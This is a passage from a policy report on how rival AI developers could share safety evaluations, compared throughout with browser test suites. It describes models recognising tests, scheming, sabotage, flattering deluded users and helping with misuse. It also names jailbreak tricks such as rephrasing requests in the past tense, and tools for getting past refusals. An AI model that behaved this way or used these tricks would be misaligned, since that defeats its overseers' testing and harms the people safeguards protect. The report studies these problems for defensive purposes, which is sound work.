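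JPEG XL has made some progress since then. The group made it one of the four subjects to investigate in 2026 and planned to write the missing tests. Mozilla had asked Google's researchers for a version in Rust, a programming language that prevents many common security flaws, and by February 2026 Firefox and Chrome were trying it out. So a veto can delay a feature for years without ending work on it, and explaining an objection can help others address it.

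A similar veto would do more harm in a safety suite. When a browser maker blocks a feature, web developers go without something useful. An AI developer that could secretly block a test might remove the one its next model was likely to fail.

### Why a public suite works for browser makers

Browser makers lose almost nothing by publishing their tests, because rivals can already read in the specification what a browser should do, and a test mostly turns that into code. Even a company that uses the suite without contributing helps the others, because its browser becomes more compatible with theirs. WPT can therefore be open to everyone, whereas GENIVI had to reserve some benefits for members to discourage free-riding.

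The specification also defines the correct behavior, and no company can change it alone. It is not completely neutral, since browser makers help write it and have particular influence at WHATWG, but they have usually debated the correct behavior before anyone counts passes and failures. Where they have not, Interop tends to leave the feature out of the scores or carry it over to the following year, as it did with Anchor Positioning.

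Browser makers also risk little by admitting failures. A low score does not stop anyone from releasing a browser, and most of Firefox's failures at the start of Interop 2025 were for features it lacked or had only partly built, so Mozilla could announce its starting score of 46. The companies had also chosen the features together, so each had already accepted that it might start badly.

Finally, browser engineers are supposed to write code that passes the tests. An engineer who studies a failing test and changes the browser until it passes has usually fixed the browser. But an AI developer that trains a model on its safety tests can no longer use them to measure how dangerous the model is. Browser engineers can also satisfy a test too narrowly, as happened with Anchor Positioning, but the remedy is to write and publish more tests.

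## Which parts of a safety evaluation rivals can share

Browser makers can publish their tests because a browser that passes them usually works better. AI developers cannot publish a whole safety evaluation in the same way, but they may be able to share some of its six parts: tasks, harness, elicitation, grader, threshold for action and published report. Rivals gain most from sharing a part that is expensive to build, reveals little about their own models and still works after everyone has seen it. The harness meets these criteria best, and elicitation meets them least.

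### Tasks

Good evaluation tasks take a lot of expert time to build. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, spent thousands of hours building its evaluation suites. Developers that build their own suites can also leave gaps. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on long virology tasks it had developed with SecureBio, but did not evaluate chemical risk. A shared suite could cover both risks, and developers could split the cost.

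Sharing evaluation tasks reveals little about how a developer builds its models, but it does show rivals which dangers the developer is worried about. A very hard new task may also suggest what the developer expects its next model to be able to do.

AILuminate is a shared set of safety tasks from MLCommons, a consortium that grew out of a project to measure computing speed. MLCommons has the same US tax status that GENIVI had. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a working group that anyone could join. The paper's co-authors include engineers from Google, Meta, Nvidia and Intel. The group made design decisions by consensus, while MLCommons' contractors handled most business and infrastructure decisions.

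AILuminate measures how well a chatbot resists requests for harmful material in 12 hazard categories:

- violent crimes
- non-violent crimes
- sex-related crimes
- child sexual exploitation
- indiscriminate weapons, such as biological and chemical ones
- suicide and self-harm
- intellectual property
- privacy
- defamation
- hate
- sexual content
- specialised advice, for example on health, law or elections

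Each test consists of one prompt and one response, so a good grade means the chatbot rarely gives a harmful answer to a direct request. It provides little evidence of what the underlying model could do if someone removed its safeguards, which dangerous-capability tests are meant to measure.

The benchmark has 24,000 prompts in each language, half of them public and half confidential. MLCommons offers it in English and French and is developing Chinese and Hindi versions. MLCommons' *Technical Users* lists four ways a developer can use it.

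| Version | Prompts | Grader | May the developer publish the result under MLCommons' name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200, under an open licence | Public model, such as Llama Guard | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000 | Public model | No |
| Online practice | 12,000 | MLCommons' private grader | No |
| Official test | 12,000, confidential | MLCommons' private grader | Yes |

For the official test, the developer gives MLCommons access to its chatbot over the internet. MLCommons sends the prompts one at a time, collects the responses and grades them, so the developer never receives the list of prompts or the grader. AIwire (2024) reported at the launch that none of the tested models had been exposed to the prompts beforehand. A Google engineer can therefore help define a hazard without having the prompts that will test Google's model.

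A developer that runs the chatbot on its own computers could still record all 12,000 prompts as they arrive. MLCommons says it updates the prompts regularly, which limits the value of such a record but means it has to keep paying for new ones.

### Why published tests wear out

People copy public test questions into papers and websites, and developers collect those pages as training data. Developers can therefore train a model on the questions without meaning to cheat.

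In February 2026 OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software problems for models to fix. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) gives two reasons: models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Keeping the benchmark secret might have kept its problems out of training data, but it would also have made the faulty tests harder for outsiders to find.

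When a model has already seen a test's questions, the resulting error depends on what the test measures. A model that has memorised the answers to a virology test scores too high and looks more dangerous than it is, which could cause a false alarm. On a test of behaviour, such as AILuminate, a model that has trained on the prompts looks safer than it is. This second error is worse, and developers have a commercial incentive to cause it.

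Keeping the questions secret does not fully solve this, because a model can also learn from similar ones. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) reports experiments on older Claude models. Training a model directly on cases like those in a test improved its score on the test but not its results in separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked better, cutting the model's own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, although the training looked quite different from the test.

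AILuminate is vulnerable to the same problem. MLCommons expects its offline practice test to give broadly the same results as the official one, and it invites developers to keep practising until their chatbot is ready. Practice is useful if it makes the chatbot refuse harmful requests in general. But if the chatbot has only learned to handle prompts in AILuminate's style, its official grade will overstate its safety, and the hidden prompts won't reveal this because they are in the same style.

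Hidden prompts are better at detecting memorisation. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful responses to 1% of the practice prompts and 2% of the hidden ones. With 12,000 prompts in each set, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 0.3 percentage points. If the two sets are equally hard, the chatbot was probably trained on the practice prompts.

A held-out test set stays secret so that models cannot train on it, but someone has to guard it and write replacement questions, and outsiders cannot check its quality. Users of AILuminate therefore have to trust MLCommons about the quality of the hidden half of the prompts. MLCommons warns that the prompts are artificial and that results vary considerably with the choice of prompts and with errors in automatic grading.

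### Tasks that are too dangerous to publish

Some tasks could help malicious people do harm even if no model ever trained on them. In the virology example, the marking scheme explains how to fix each failed procedure, so the questions and marking scheme together make a troubleshooting manual for someone trying to grow a virus. A cyber task may contain a working attack on software that people still use.

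Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) warn in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities involve sensitive national security information, which could leak to the other side. They consider research on shared protocols a better subject for cooperation. They are writing about rival states, and companies within one country can probably share more than the United States and China can. But each company that holds a copy of the marking scheme adds another place someone could steal it from.

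Developers could share their methods while keeping the test questions private. They might agree on which steps of growing a virus a test should cover, how many virologists should check each question, and how to measure human performance. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists several papers of this kind, including a December 2024 classification of biological safety evaluations and a July 2026 brief on testing for weapons and cyber risks in several languages.

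This is much safer than exchanging questions but saves much less. Each developer still has to pay virologists to write its own questions, and the scores are hard to compare. If one model scores 55 on its maker's questions and another scores 40 on a different set, the first may be more dangerous or may have had an easier test.

A trusted third party could instead hold one set of questions and run it on every developer's model. That would keep most of the saving and make the scores comparable. AISI already tests models from several companies, and *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) puts the number of models tested at more than 30. METR, a non-profit evaluator, has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR is funded by donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, but it relies on companies for access and free model use, and it could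 not test a model before release without their permission.

### The harness

AISI released its harness, Inspect, as open-source software in May 2024. It now develops Inspect with Meridian Labs, a non-profit founded by Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* documentation divides an evaluation into a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The virology test would run as follows:

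1. The dataset supplies a question and a target, which here is the virologists' marking guidance.
2. The solver obtains an answer. A simple solver sends the question to the model once. A more elaborate one runs the model as an agent, which can search the web, write and run code, look at the result and try again.
3. If the model runs code, Inspect can confine it to a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from the evaluator's own machines.
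4. The evaluator can set limits on messages, time or cost, and Inspect stops the model when it reaches one.
5. The scorer compares the answer with the target, either by matching text or by asking a model to judge.
6. Inspect saves a log of the questions, answers, actions and scores, so that other people can examine the run or repeat it.

Inspect works with models from more than 20 providers. An evaluator with the right access can switch from an OpenAI model to an Anthropic one by changing the model name in a command.

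Several rivals use Inspect. Husain (2025), in *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals*, names Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI's Grok. Husain was summarising a talk by Allaire, so the list comes from the Inspect project itself, and it does not show how much of each company's testing runs on Inspect. The UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* adds that METR has built its evaluation platform on Inspect. By June 2026 more than 240 people had contributed code, and UK AI Security Institute staff had earlier said the contributors included frontier developers.

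Anyone can propose a change to Inspect, but its maintainers decide whether to accept it. Users have no vote and no equivalent of W3C's formal objection. Inspect's maintainers work more like WHATWG's editors, except that they do not answer to the companies whose products the tool tests. A company that dislikes their decisions can copy the code and develop its own version, as Google did with WebKit.

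Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* describes what a user gains and loses by switching. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had written its own harness and run tens of thousands of test samples on it. Moving to Inspect would take weeks and introduce new bugs. Apollo would also have less control over the design and might wait longer for features it needed. In return, it would get features it would have needed months to build, such as secure sandboxes, and could exchange evaluations with partners without rewriting them. Apollo switched after a three-month trial, partly because Inspect's team often answered complex questions within hours.

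A harness also reveals very little, because it contains no dangerous questions and a developer can run it privately on an unreleased model. Publishing it carries some risk, since a model trained on the code may recognise the format of a test. Bucknall and colleagues also mention that a partner might hide a backdoor in jointly developed infrastructure. A backdoor is easier to find in open code, but only if someone reviews it.

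Maintaining the tests that run on Inspect has proved harder. Inspect Evals is a separate collection of over 200 ready-made evaluations, whose users have included AISI, METR and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Arcadia Impact, which then maintained the collection, described problems users had reported in *Inspect Evals*, a 2025 funding appeal. Some evaluations crashed, and others failed without warning, for example because a model had found a way to score highly without doing the task. Users therefore ran their own checks, duplicating work that a shared collection is supposed to save.

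Arcadia had asked for enough money to employ three full-time staff, but its contract with AISI would pay for only 1.2. It needed another $50,000 to cover three months, and individual donors provided it. That is a tiny amount for a frontier developer, so free-riding is a likely reason that donors paid it rather than developers.

Generality Labs, another non-profit, now maintains Inspect Evals and has tightened the rules. The collection no longer accepts code for new evaluations, according to Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide*. Authors keep their code elsewhere and list their evaluations in a register. Only pre-approved contributors may change the existing code, according to Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0*, but everyone else can report a problem and upload logs that demonstrate it. Web Platform Tests still accepts tests from anyone.

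### Petri and models that recognise a test

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for testing how models behave. An auditor model reads a short starting instruction, invents a situation and talks with the model under test. For example, it might play a manager who asks the model to hide a safety problem. A third model, the judge, then scores the transcript for deception and other bad behaviour. The announcement, *Petri*, describes tests of 14 frontier models with 111 starting instructions. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 more scenarios.

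Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. AISI has used it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* mentions its use in Anthropic's collaboration with OpenAI.

In May 2026, Anthropic transferred development of its AI test tool Petri to Meridian Labs, the non-profit that also works on Inspect (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic explained that Petri should be independent of any AI developer so that others would see its results as neutral. Google, for example, would have little reason to accept a bad result from a tool that Anthropic could change before the next test.

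Petri stays useful longer than a fixed list of questions because the auditor improvises a different conversation each time, but this also makes results harder to compare. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out that two runs of nominally the same scenario can differ in the simulated data, the user's replies and the software around the model. If one developer's model behaves worse than another's, it may be because it was tested in a more tempting situation.

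Secret or improvised questions also don't solve the problem of evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested and may behave better than it would in normal use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. This makes a good score much weaker evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere, although it does not show that the model behaved better as a result.

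Evaluators can make tests more realistic, but they need material that developers keep private. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, supplied Petri's auditor with system prompts (the standing instructions that a product gives its model), tool definitions and code from real use. Their measure of how well the audits passed for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. In an earlier study, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute had to reverse-engineer Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, to build a convincing setting. They still found that two Claude models could tell evaluation from deployment when prompted to.

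Petri's new add-on, Dish, lets developers share the tool without sharing this material. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes the add-on as joint work with an AISI team. The model under test runs inside its real product software, with its own system prompt and tools, and the auditor talks to it as a customer would. Developers can run Dish in-house, so rivals can use the same auditor and scoring without seeing each other's products. GENIVI's members divided the layer manager in much the same way.

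### Elicitation

Safety work and commercial work are hardest to separate in elicitation, because the skills that get the most out of a model in a test also help engineers build a coding agent that customers will pay for. A developer that showed rivals how it trained a copy of its model not to refuse might reveal how it trains its models in general. Publishing the method could also help criminals remove the safeguards from open-weight models.

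Inspect's design lets evaluators keep these methods private. An older version of the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* documentation explains that separate software packages can supply elicitation techniques. AISI publishes Inspect, but according to Husain it also has an internal package, called sheppard, with ways of getting around a model's refusals. Its staff can add one of these to an evaluation as an extra step.

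The cost-sharing test used earlier for GENIVI shows why developers would treat the two parts differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a harness and a set of elicitation techniques each cost $4 million a year. Four developers could share either one, and coordination would cost each of them $500,000. The saving for each developer is the same in both cases:

$4 million × (1 − 1/4) − $0.5 million = $2.5 million a year.

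Customers never see the harness, so exclusive use of it is worth almost nothing and the developer should share it. Elicitation techniques may improve the developer's products as well as its evaluations. If its revenue is $20 billion a year, the techniques need to add only one dollar for every $8,000 of revenue, after costs, to be worth as much as the saving from sharing. That saving is probably smaller than the formula predicts, because a technique that works on one company's model may need changes before it works on another's.

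Developers could still agree on how many attempts and how much computing power to allow a model in each test, without revealing their prompts. If a model succeeds at a cyber task in 20% of attempts, its chance of at least one success in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. One developer could report 20% and another 67% for equally capable models. According to a summary of work published in 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute, allowing an agent more computing power changes both its measured capability and the apparent speed of AI progress.

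AI companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice to help show that they comply with EU law. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Code already has a general rule that signatories must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model. But if a company keeps the state of the art secret, outsiders cannot tell whether it has met the standard.

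An outside evaluator could check by trying to get a higher score from the model than the developer did. If a developer reported the score of 25 from the earlier virology example and an outsider with a few weeks of access reached 55, the developer would need to explain the gap. The Code requires outside evaluation, with some exceptions, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the access that evaluators should get, including access to the model's internal workings, its written reasoning and the versions with the fewest safeguards.

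Such access could expose the know-how that a developer wants to protect. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that outside assessors work within a developer, under stronger security controls, so that they can examine sensitive systems without taking copies away. It acknowledges difficulties with security, intellectual property, law and the supply of qualified people. Assessors who visit several rivals would also carry knowledge between them, even if they took no documents.

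### Graders

Rivals could share the cost of checking the AI models that grade safety tests. Tests that can be marked with an answer key cost almost nothing to grade, but many safety tests have open-ended answers, and few developers can afford to have experts read thousands of them for every new model. Developers use AI models as graders instead, and then need people to check the grading.

MLCommons built AILuminate's private grader by combining several public safety models and training them further on its own guidelines. People rate a small percentage of the responses to check the grader's accuracy. Even a low error rate matters because a chatbot must give harmful responses to fewer than 0.1% of prompts, or 12 out of 12,000, to earn the top grade, Excellent. If the grader wrongly marked one in 200 harmless responses as harmful, a perfect chatbot would appear to have given 60 harmful responses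 and miss the top grade.

A public grader becomes less useful over time for much the same reason as public questions. A developer that has a copy can try thousands of responses and train its model towards those that pass, including harmful ones that the grader misses. MLCommons therefore keeps its best grader private. Developers can't look inside it, but they can use it through the online practice test and learn something from which responses it rejects.

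Rivals also have to decide whose model should grade the answers. In one of Inspect's built-in scorers, the model under test grades its own answers unless the evaluator chooses another grader. That may be fine for a simple factual quiz, but a developer could hardly publish a safety score produced that way. If everyone used Claude as the grader, Google and OpenAI would depend on a competitor's model to grade theirs, and they might have to send transcripts from unreleased models to Anthropic. A neutral body with its own grader avoids both problems, although it also has to see the transcripts.

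The marking guidelines are easier to share than the grader. MLCommons publishes its definitions of the 12 hazards and its rules for judging responses, so outsiders can criticise them without learning the hidden prompts. Guidelines for a virology evaluation would contain laboratory advice, so developers would have to restrict them along with the questions.

### Thresholds

A threshold costs very little to write, so sharing one saves little money, but working out what it should be can be expensive. In the virology example, somebody has to pay virologists to take the test. Rivals can share the virologists' scores without revealing anything about their models.

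AILuminate instead grades a chatbot by comparing it with a reference system based on fairly small, openly available models. If the reference system gave 240 harmful responses, a chatbot that gave between 120 and 360 would be Good, and one that gave more than 720 would be Poor. These grades help a business choose between products, but they would be a bad way to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, because a model that can help someone make a weapon is no safer when its competitors can do the same.

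Unlike most safety thresholds, the grades also do not commit anyone to act. Developers will find it much easier to agree on what a score means than on when to delay a launch. The Frontier Model Forum has published papers on thresholds, including one on biological risks in May 2025, but companies still set their own. In late 2025, for example, Anthropic used levels from its own safety policy, one of which covers help to people with little expertise.

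Publishing a threshold does not make the test easier, but it does tell developers what score to stay below. If the threshold is 40, a developer might stop improving its elicitation once its model scores 39. A shared threshold therefore needs the agreed minimum effort described above. For now, rivals can most easily share the definition of a dangerous capability and the human scores, while each company remains responsible for its own decision to release.

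### Reports

A common report format would save time mainly for readers, who currently have to work out whether two companies ran the same test. It could require each developer to state which version of the model it tested, whether that version refused dangerous requests, which tools and how many attempts the model was given, and how often the grader was wrong. Developers could report all of this without publishing their prompts.

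The results are more sensitive. The Forum's proposed levels of disclosure would restrict hazardous details, but rivals would still learn about upcoming models from reports published before release. A developer could avoid that by publishing on the day of release, though outsiders would then have no chance to object beforehand.

MLCommons controls the use of its name to make reports more reliable. Companies may publish only official test results under that name, so they cannot advertise their best practice run as an AILuminate grade, though they can still practise until they expect a good result. MLCommons is more cautious with its draft test of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. That test focuses on open-weight models, and its report does not name them. Withholding the names is reasonable while the method may still be wrong, but it means buyers cannot use the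 results to choose a product.

A report in a standard format can still be false. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for outsiders to verify developers' safety claims, using secure access to the companies' unpublished information. An auditor could check a published score against the harness's log, which is much easier if every developer uses the same log format.

The table gives the most promising division for each part.

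| Part | What sharing saves | What it reveals to a rival | Does publication spoil it? | Where the line falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Months of expert work | Which dangers worry the developer | Yes, and some tasks are dangerous in themselves | Share methods and practice tasks; a third party holds the rest |
| Harness | Duplicate engineering | Very little | Hardly, though models may learn to recognise it | Share the code; keep product settings private |
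| Elicitation | Research and trial runs | Training and product know-how | It can help people remove safeguards | Share the minimum effort; keep the techniques private |
| Grader | Human checking | Transcripts, if a rival runs it | Yes, if developers can train against it | Share guidelines that are safe to publish; a neutral body runs the grader |
| Threshold | The cost of measuring human performance | What would delay a launch | No, but developers can aim just below it | Share definitions and human scores; each firm decides on release |
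| Report | Readers' time and duplicate auditing | Plans and weaknesses of new models | Only if it includes hazardous details | Share the format and main result; restrict dangerous details |

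## What AI developers have done together so far

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do not yet jointly maintain a safety evaluation suite. The closest any of them had come by late 2026 was in the summer of 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own tests on the other's models.

### The Anthropic and OpenAI exercise

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models that ran ChatGPT at the time. All of these models were already publicly available, and OpenAI accessed the Claude models through the same API as customers (OpenAI, 2025). Each company relaxed some of its models' external safeguards because they would have interfered with the tests.

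OpenAI also ran its tests on four of its own models for comparison. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and both Claude models are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The tests fell into four categories.

| Family | What OpenAI did | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction hierarchy | Gave the model standing instructions, such as to keep a password secret, and tried to talk it out of them | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores on the password test |
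| Jailbreaking | Disguised 60 forbidden requests in about 20 ways each | The reasoning models mostly resisted; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave in more often |
| Hallucination | Asked factual questions without letting the model search the web | The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time; OpenAI's models gave more right answers and more wrong ones |
| Scheming | Put the model in 13 simulated jobs that tempted it to cheat or lie, 100 times each | o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least, and there was almost no difference between the two companies |

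Some of these results depended heavily on how OpenAI had built the test. In the jailbreak test, the Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI's staff read many of the failures and attributed most of the gap to errors by the automatic grader. In one case, a landlord who despised children and disabled people asked how to keep them out without saying so. Sonnet 4 passed by refusing, but the grader failed Opus 4 for explaining how to screen tenants lawfully. Such errors affected every model but were more common for Claude.

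The two companies' products also take instructions differently. OpenAI's models accept a "developer message", which ranks between the system's instructions and the user's. Claude had no equivalent, so OpenAI left the message out to make the comparison fairer. In a test where the model plays a maths tutor and must not give away the answer, adding the message raised o3's score above 0.98 and GPT-4.1's above 0.75. A harness that treats every model identically may therefore test some without a protection they have in real use.

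OpenAI developed almost all of the scheming tests with Apollo Research by looking for situations in which OpenAI's smaller models misbehaved. Tests made this way find the weak points of the models they were developed on, and another company's models may have different ones.

The hallucination results raise a question that better engineering would not settle. OpenAI found that o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers on one set of questions, although Claude attempted far fewer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cautious model gets 15 questions right and 15 wrong and declines 70, while a bold one gets 45 right and 45 wrong and declines 10. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer costs c points, their scores are

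15 − 15c and 45 − 45c.

The bold model scores higher if c, the penalty for a wrong answer, is less than 1, and the cautious one scores higher if c is more than 1. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to agree on c before they could share this test, and each has a model that scores better under a different value.

OpenAI warned readers not to draw sweeping conclusions, because it knew its own models better than it knew Claude. It had also designed the scenarios to be difficult, so the failure rates do not measure how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use.

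### What Anthropic found

Anthropic used simulated scenarios to test models for cooperation with misuse, sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them when they are wrong), sabotage and self-preservation. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), no model seemed seriously misaligned, and o3 behaved best. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs.

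Anthropic's models did not do better than OpenAI's on every test. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI* reports that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 both tended to go along with users who seemed delusional, especially in long conversations. The Claude models were also more likely to make vaguely spiritual proclamations, which OpenAI had not thought to test for. In its report, OpenAI welcomed these unusual scenarios as a check on how its models behave outside the areas it normally covers.

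Anthropic's results are also limited because its tests used the same relaxed safeguards and left out o3-pro, a version of o3 that works longer on each problem, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* explains. Neither company tested GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in early August.

The two sets of tests gave different impressions of o4-mini. In OpenAI's jailbreak test, it held up well against disguised requests, but in Anthropic's scenarios it was among the more cooperative models with attempted misuse. Both findings may be right, since resisting a trick and refusing an openly harmful request are different skills. However, someone who read only one of the reports would have formed the wrong overall picture of the model.

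### Sharing access instead of tests

In this exercise the two companies shared access to their models and published their findings, but neither adopted the other's suite or agreed on common questions, graders or thresholds. The arrangement has an advantage over a common suite that each developer runs on its own models, because a rival has a strong incentive to look for failures. A rival may still miss some because it doesn't know how the model usually behaves. Two companies that test each other every year might also be tempted to test less rigorously, though nothing suggests that these two did.

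This arrangement takes much more work with more participants. If each of the Frontier Model Forum's six members tested the other five, they would need 6 × 5 = 30 sets of tests and 30 access agreements. With a common suite, each member could test its own models once, or a neutral evaluator could test all six members' models. OpenAI found the exercise fairly straightforward but wanted more standardised software for the next one, and it said the American and British government evaluators were well placed to help.

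Exchanging access to models does not keep test questions secret either. The company whose model is being tested could record the questions as they arrive, as it could with AILuminate's hidden prompts.

Another limitation, noted by Felstead (2025) in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, is that the companies tested only models they had already released. A bad result could influence the next model but could not delay the release of the one being tested. Testing unreleased models would be more useful, but it would also show competitors what a company plans to release.

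### The dispute over OpenAI's access to Claude

On 1 August 2025, less than four weeks before the two reports appeared, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic accused OpenAI's engineers of breaking its terms of service by using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, shortly before GPT-5's release. The terms forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that it was doing benchmarking and safety work normal in the industry.

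The dispute was about OpenAI's general use of Claude, not the joint exercise. Techzine reports that both companies called the two matters unrelated. That fits the timing, since Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* dates the assessments to earlier in the year. Both companies also went ahead with publication. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* adds that Anthropic promised to keep access open "for the purposes of benchmarking and safety evaluations".

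OpenAI had reportedly connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with OpenAI's models on coding and creative writing, and on how it handled self-harm, defamation and sexual material involving children. That promise is hard to apply in such a case, because a product team that wanted to beat Claude and a safety team that wanted to know whether Claude refused used the same connection, and Anthropic could not easily block one without the other. If a model's owner decides which uses are allowed, a rival's right to test it is not very secure. A lasting exchange would need written terms on who may use the access, for what purposes, and who settles disagreements.

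### Whether they did it again

OpenAI called its exercise with Anthropic a pilot, but the two companies do not appear to have published a second round in 2026. Anthropic has continued to study models from across the industry without a reciprocal arrangement. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which frontier models sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data or coached whistleblowers. The five researchers came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and two other organisations, and none was from OpenAI.

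Other companies can reuse part of the 2025 exercise. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models with Petri, a tool that is now public, so OpenAI can run much the same kind of audit without Anthropic's help.

### The Forum's information-sharing agreement

The members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange information more regularly, but mostly in private. In March 2025 all of them signed an agreement that covers three kinds of information:

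- Flaws in a model or its safeguards. A member might describe a new jailbreak, or a way of corrupting training data.
- Threats from people who try to break into models or manipulate them. This includes who they are and how they work.
- Capabilities of concern, such as signs that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, carry out a serious cyberattack or operate without human control.

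The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes about a year of preparation, in which the Forum worked with the companies' experts and lawyers to decide what the agreement would cover and how to protect the firms that used it. They limited it to risks to national security and public safety. During the negotiations, the Forum also tried out briefings on material that members were publishing anyway. For example, when Anthropic published several ways of jailbreaking models, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other firms.

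Sharing is voluntary, so a member that discovers a flaw may keep it to itself. The agreement covers only members, although the Forum plans to try it with other frontier developers. Its legal and technical arrangements are meant to keep the exchanges confidential, protect each firm's intellectual property and comply with competition law. Felstead notes that very few details about them are public. Some legal doubts evidently remain, because in June 2026 the Forum's executive director, Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, asked Congress for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law.

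The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that in the first year members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, improved safety procedures and details of security flaws. The Forum said this had helped them protect their models, but it gave no numbers and no examples of a problem that one firm had fixed because another had warned it. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a public list of working jailbreaks would help attackers, but the Forum could publish how many items each member contributed without revealing any of them. Outsiders currently cannot tell whether all six members take part or whether two contribute most of the material.

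The exchange is probably useful, because the same tricks often work on several companies' models. In the 2025 exercise, OpenAI found that people could get around some safeguards by putting a forbidden request in the past tense, asking how others had once done it. The trick regularly worked on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were more vulnerable to it than to other tricks. o4-mini gave one user detailed advice on how restaurants had fooled health inspectors. A developer that learned of the trick from a rival could quickly test its own model for the same weakness.

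A collection of jailbreaks can also serve as a shared test set, since each member can run it on its own model and count how many succeed. Unlike the questions in a dangerous-capability test, these prompts keep some of their value if developers train on them, because blocking known attacks is part of the purpose. But a model trained to block 500 known jailbreaks may still fail on a new one, so a perfect score would be little evidence that the model can resist new attacks.

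The Forum has gone further in biology and cyber security, where it used the agreement to develop material on dual-use prompts, which are requests that might come from either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. The material includes guidance on how a model should respond and datasets for evaluating it. These datasets are the closest known thing to a safety evaluation that frontier developers maintain jointly. In February the Forum promised to tell the public more about them later in the year. It also intends to share privately some tools that are too sensitive to publish.

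### Reports that nobody has to follow

By the end of July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum had listed five technical reports and 18 shorter issue briefs among its publications. The technical reports cover how to assess a model's capabilities, set thresholds, reduce risks, use outside assessors and manage advanced cyber risks.

These documents describe what developers do or could do. Members do not have to follow them, and there is no conformance test to check whether they do. Eight of the 18 briefs have "preliminary", "emerging" or "early" in their titles, which suggests that the Forum does not yet consider the subject settled enough to standardize.

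A common vocabulary still has some value, because government standards bodies can more easily write rules about capability assessments if six companies mean the same thing by the term. The Forum has commented on drafts from NIST, the US standards agency. Meserole says it has also allocated more than $10 million to research and evaluations. Pooling money this way avoids the question of whose internal tests everyone should use.

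### Distillation

On 23 February 2026, a week after the progress update, the Frontier Model Forum published *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief about a threat to its members' revenue as well as to public safety. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A company may do this with its own models to make a smaller, cheaper version, but the brief is concerned with people who do it without the developer's permission.

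Someone might ask a frontier model thousands of difficult coding questions, get it to reveal its reasoning, and train a student model on the results. The Forum argues that the student learns the teacher's skills but not its safeguards. It may become good at finding software flaws without being trained to refuse criminals who ask for help. Meserole adds that if the student's developer releases it openly, anyone can use it and nobody can block an abusive account.

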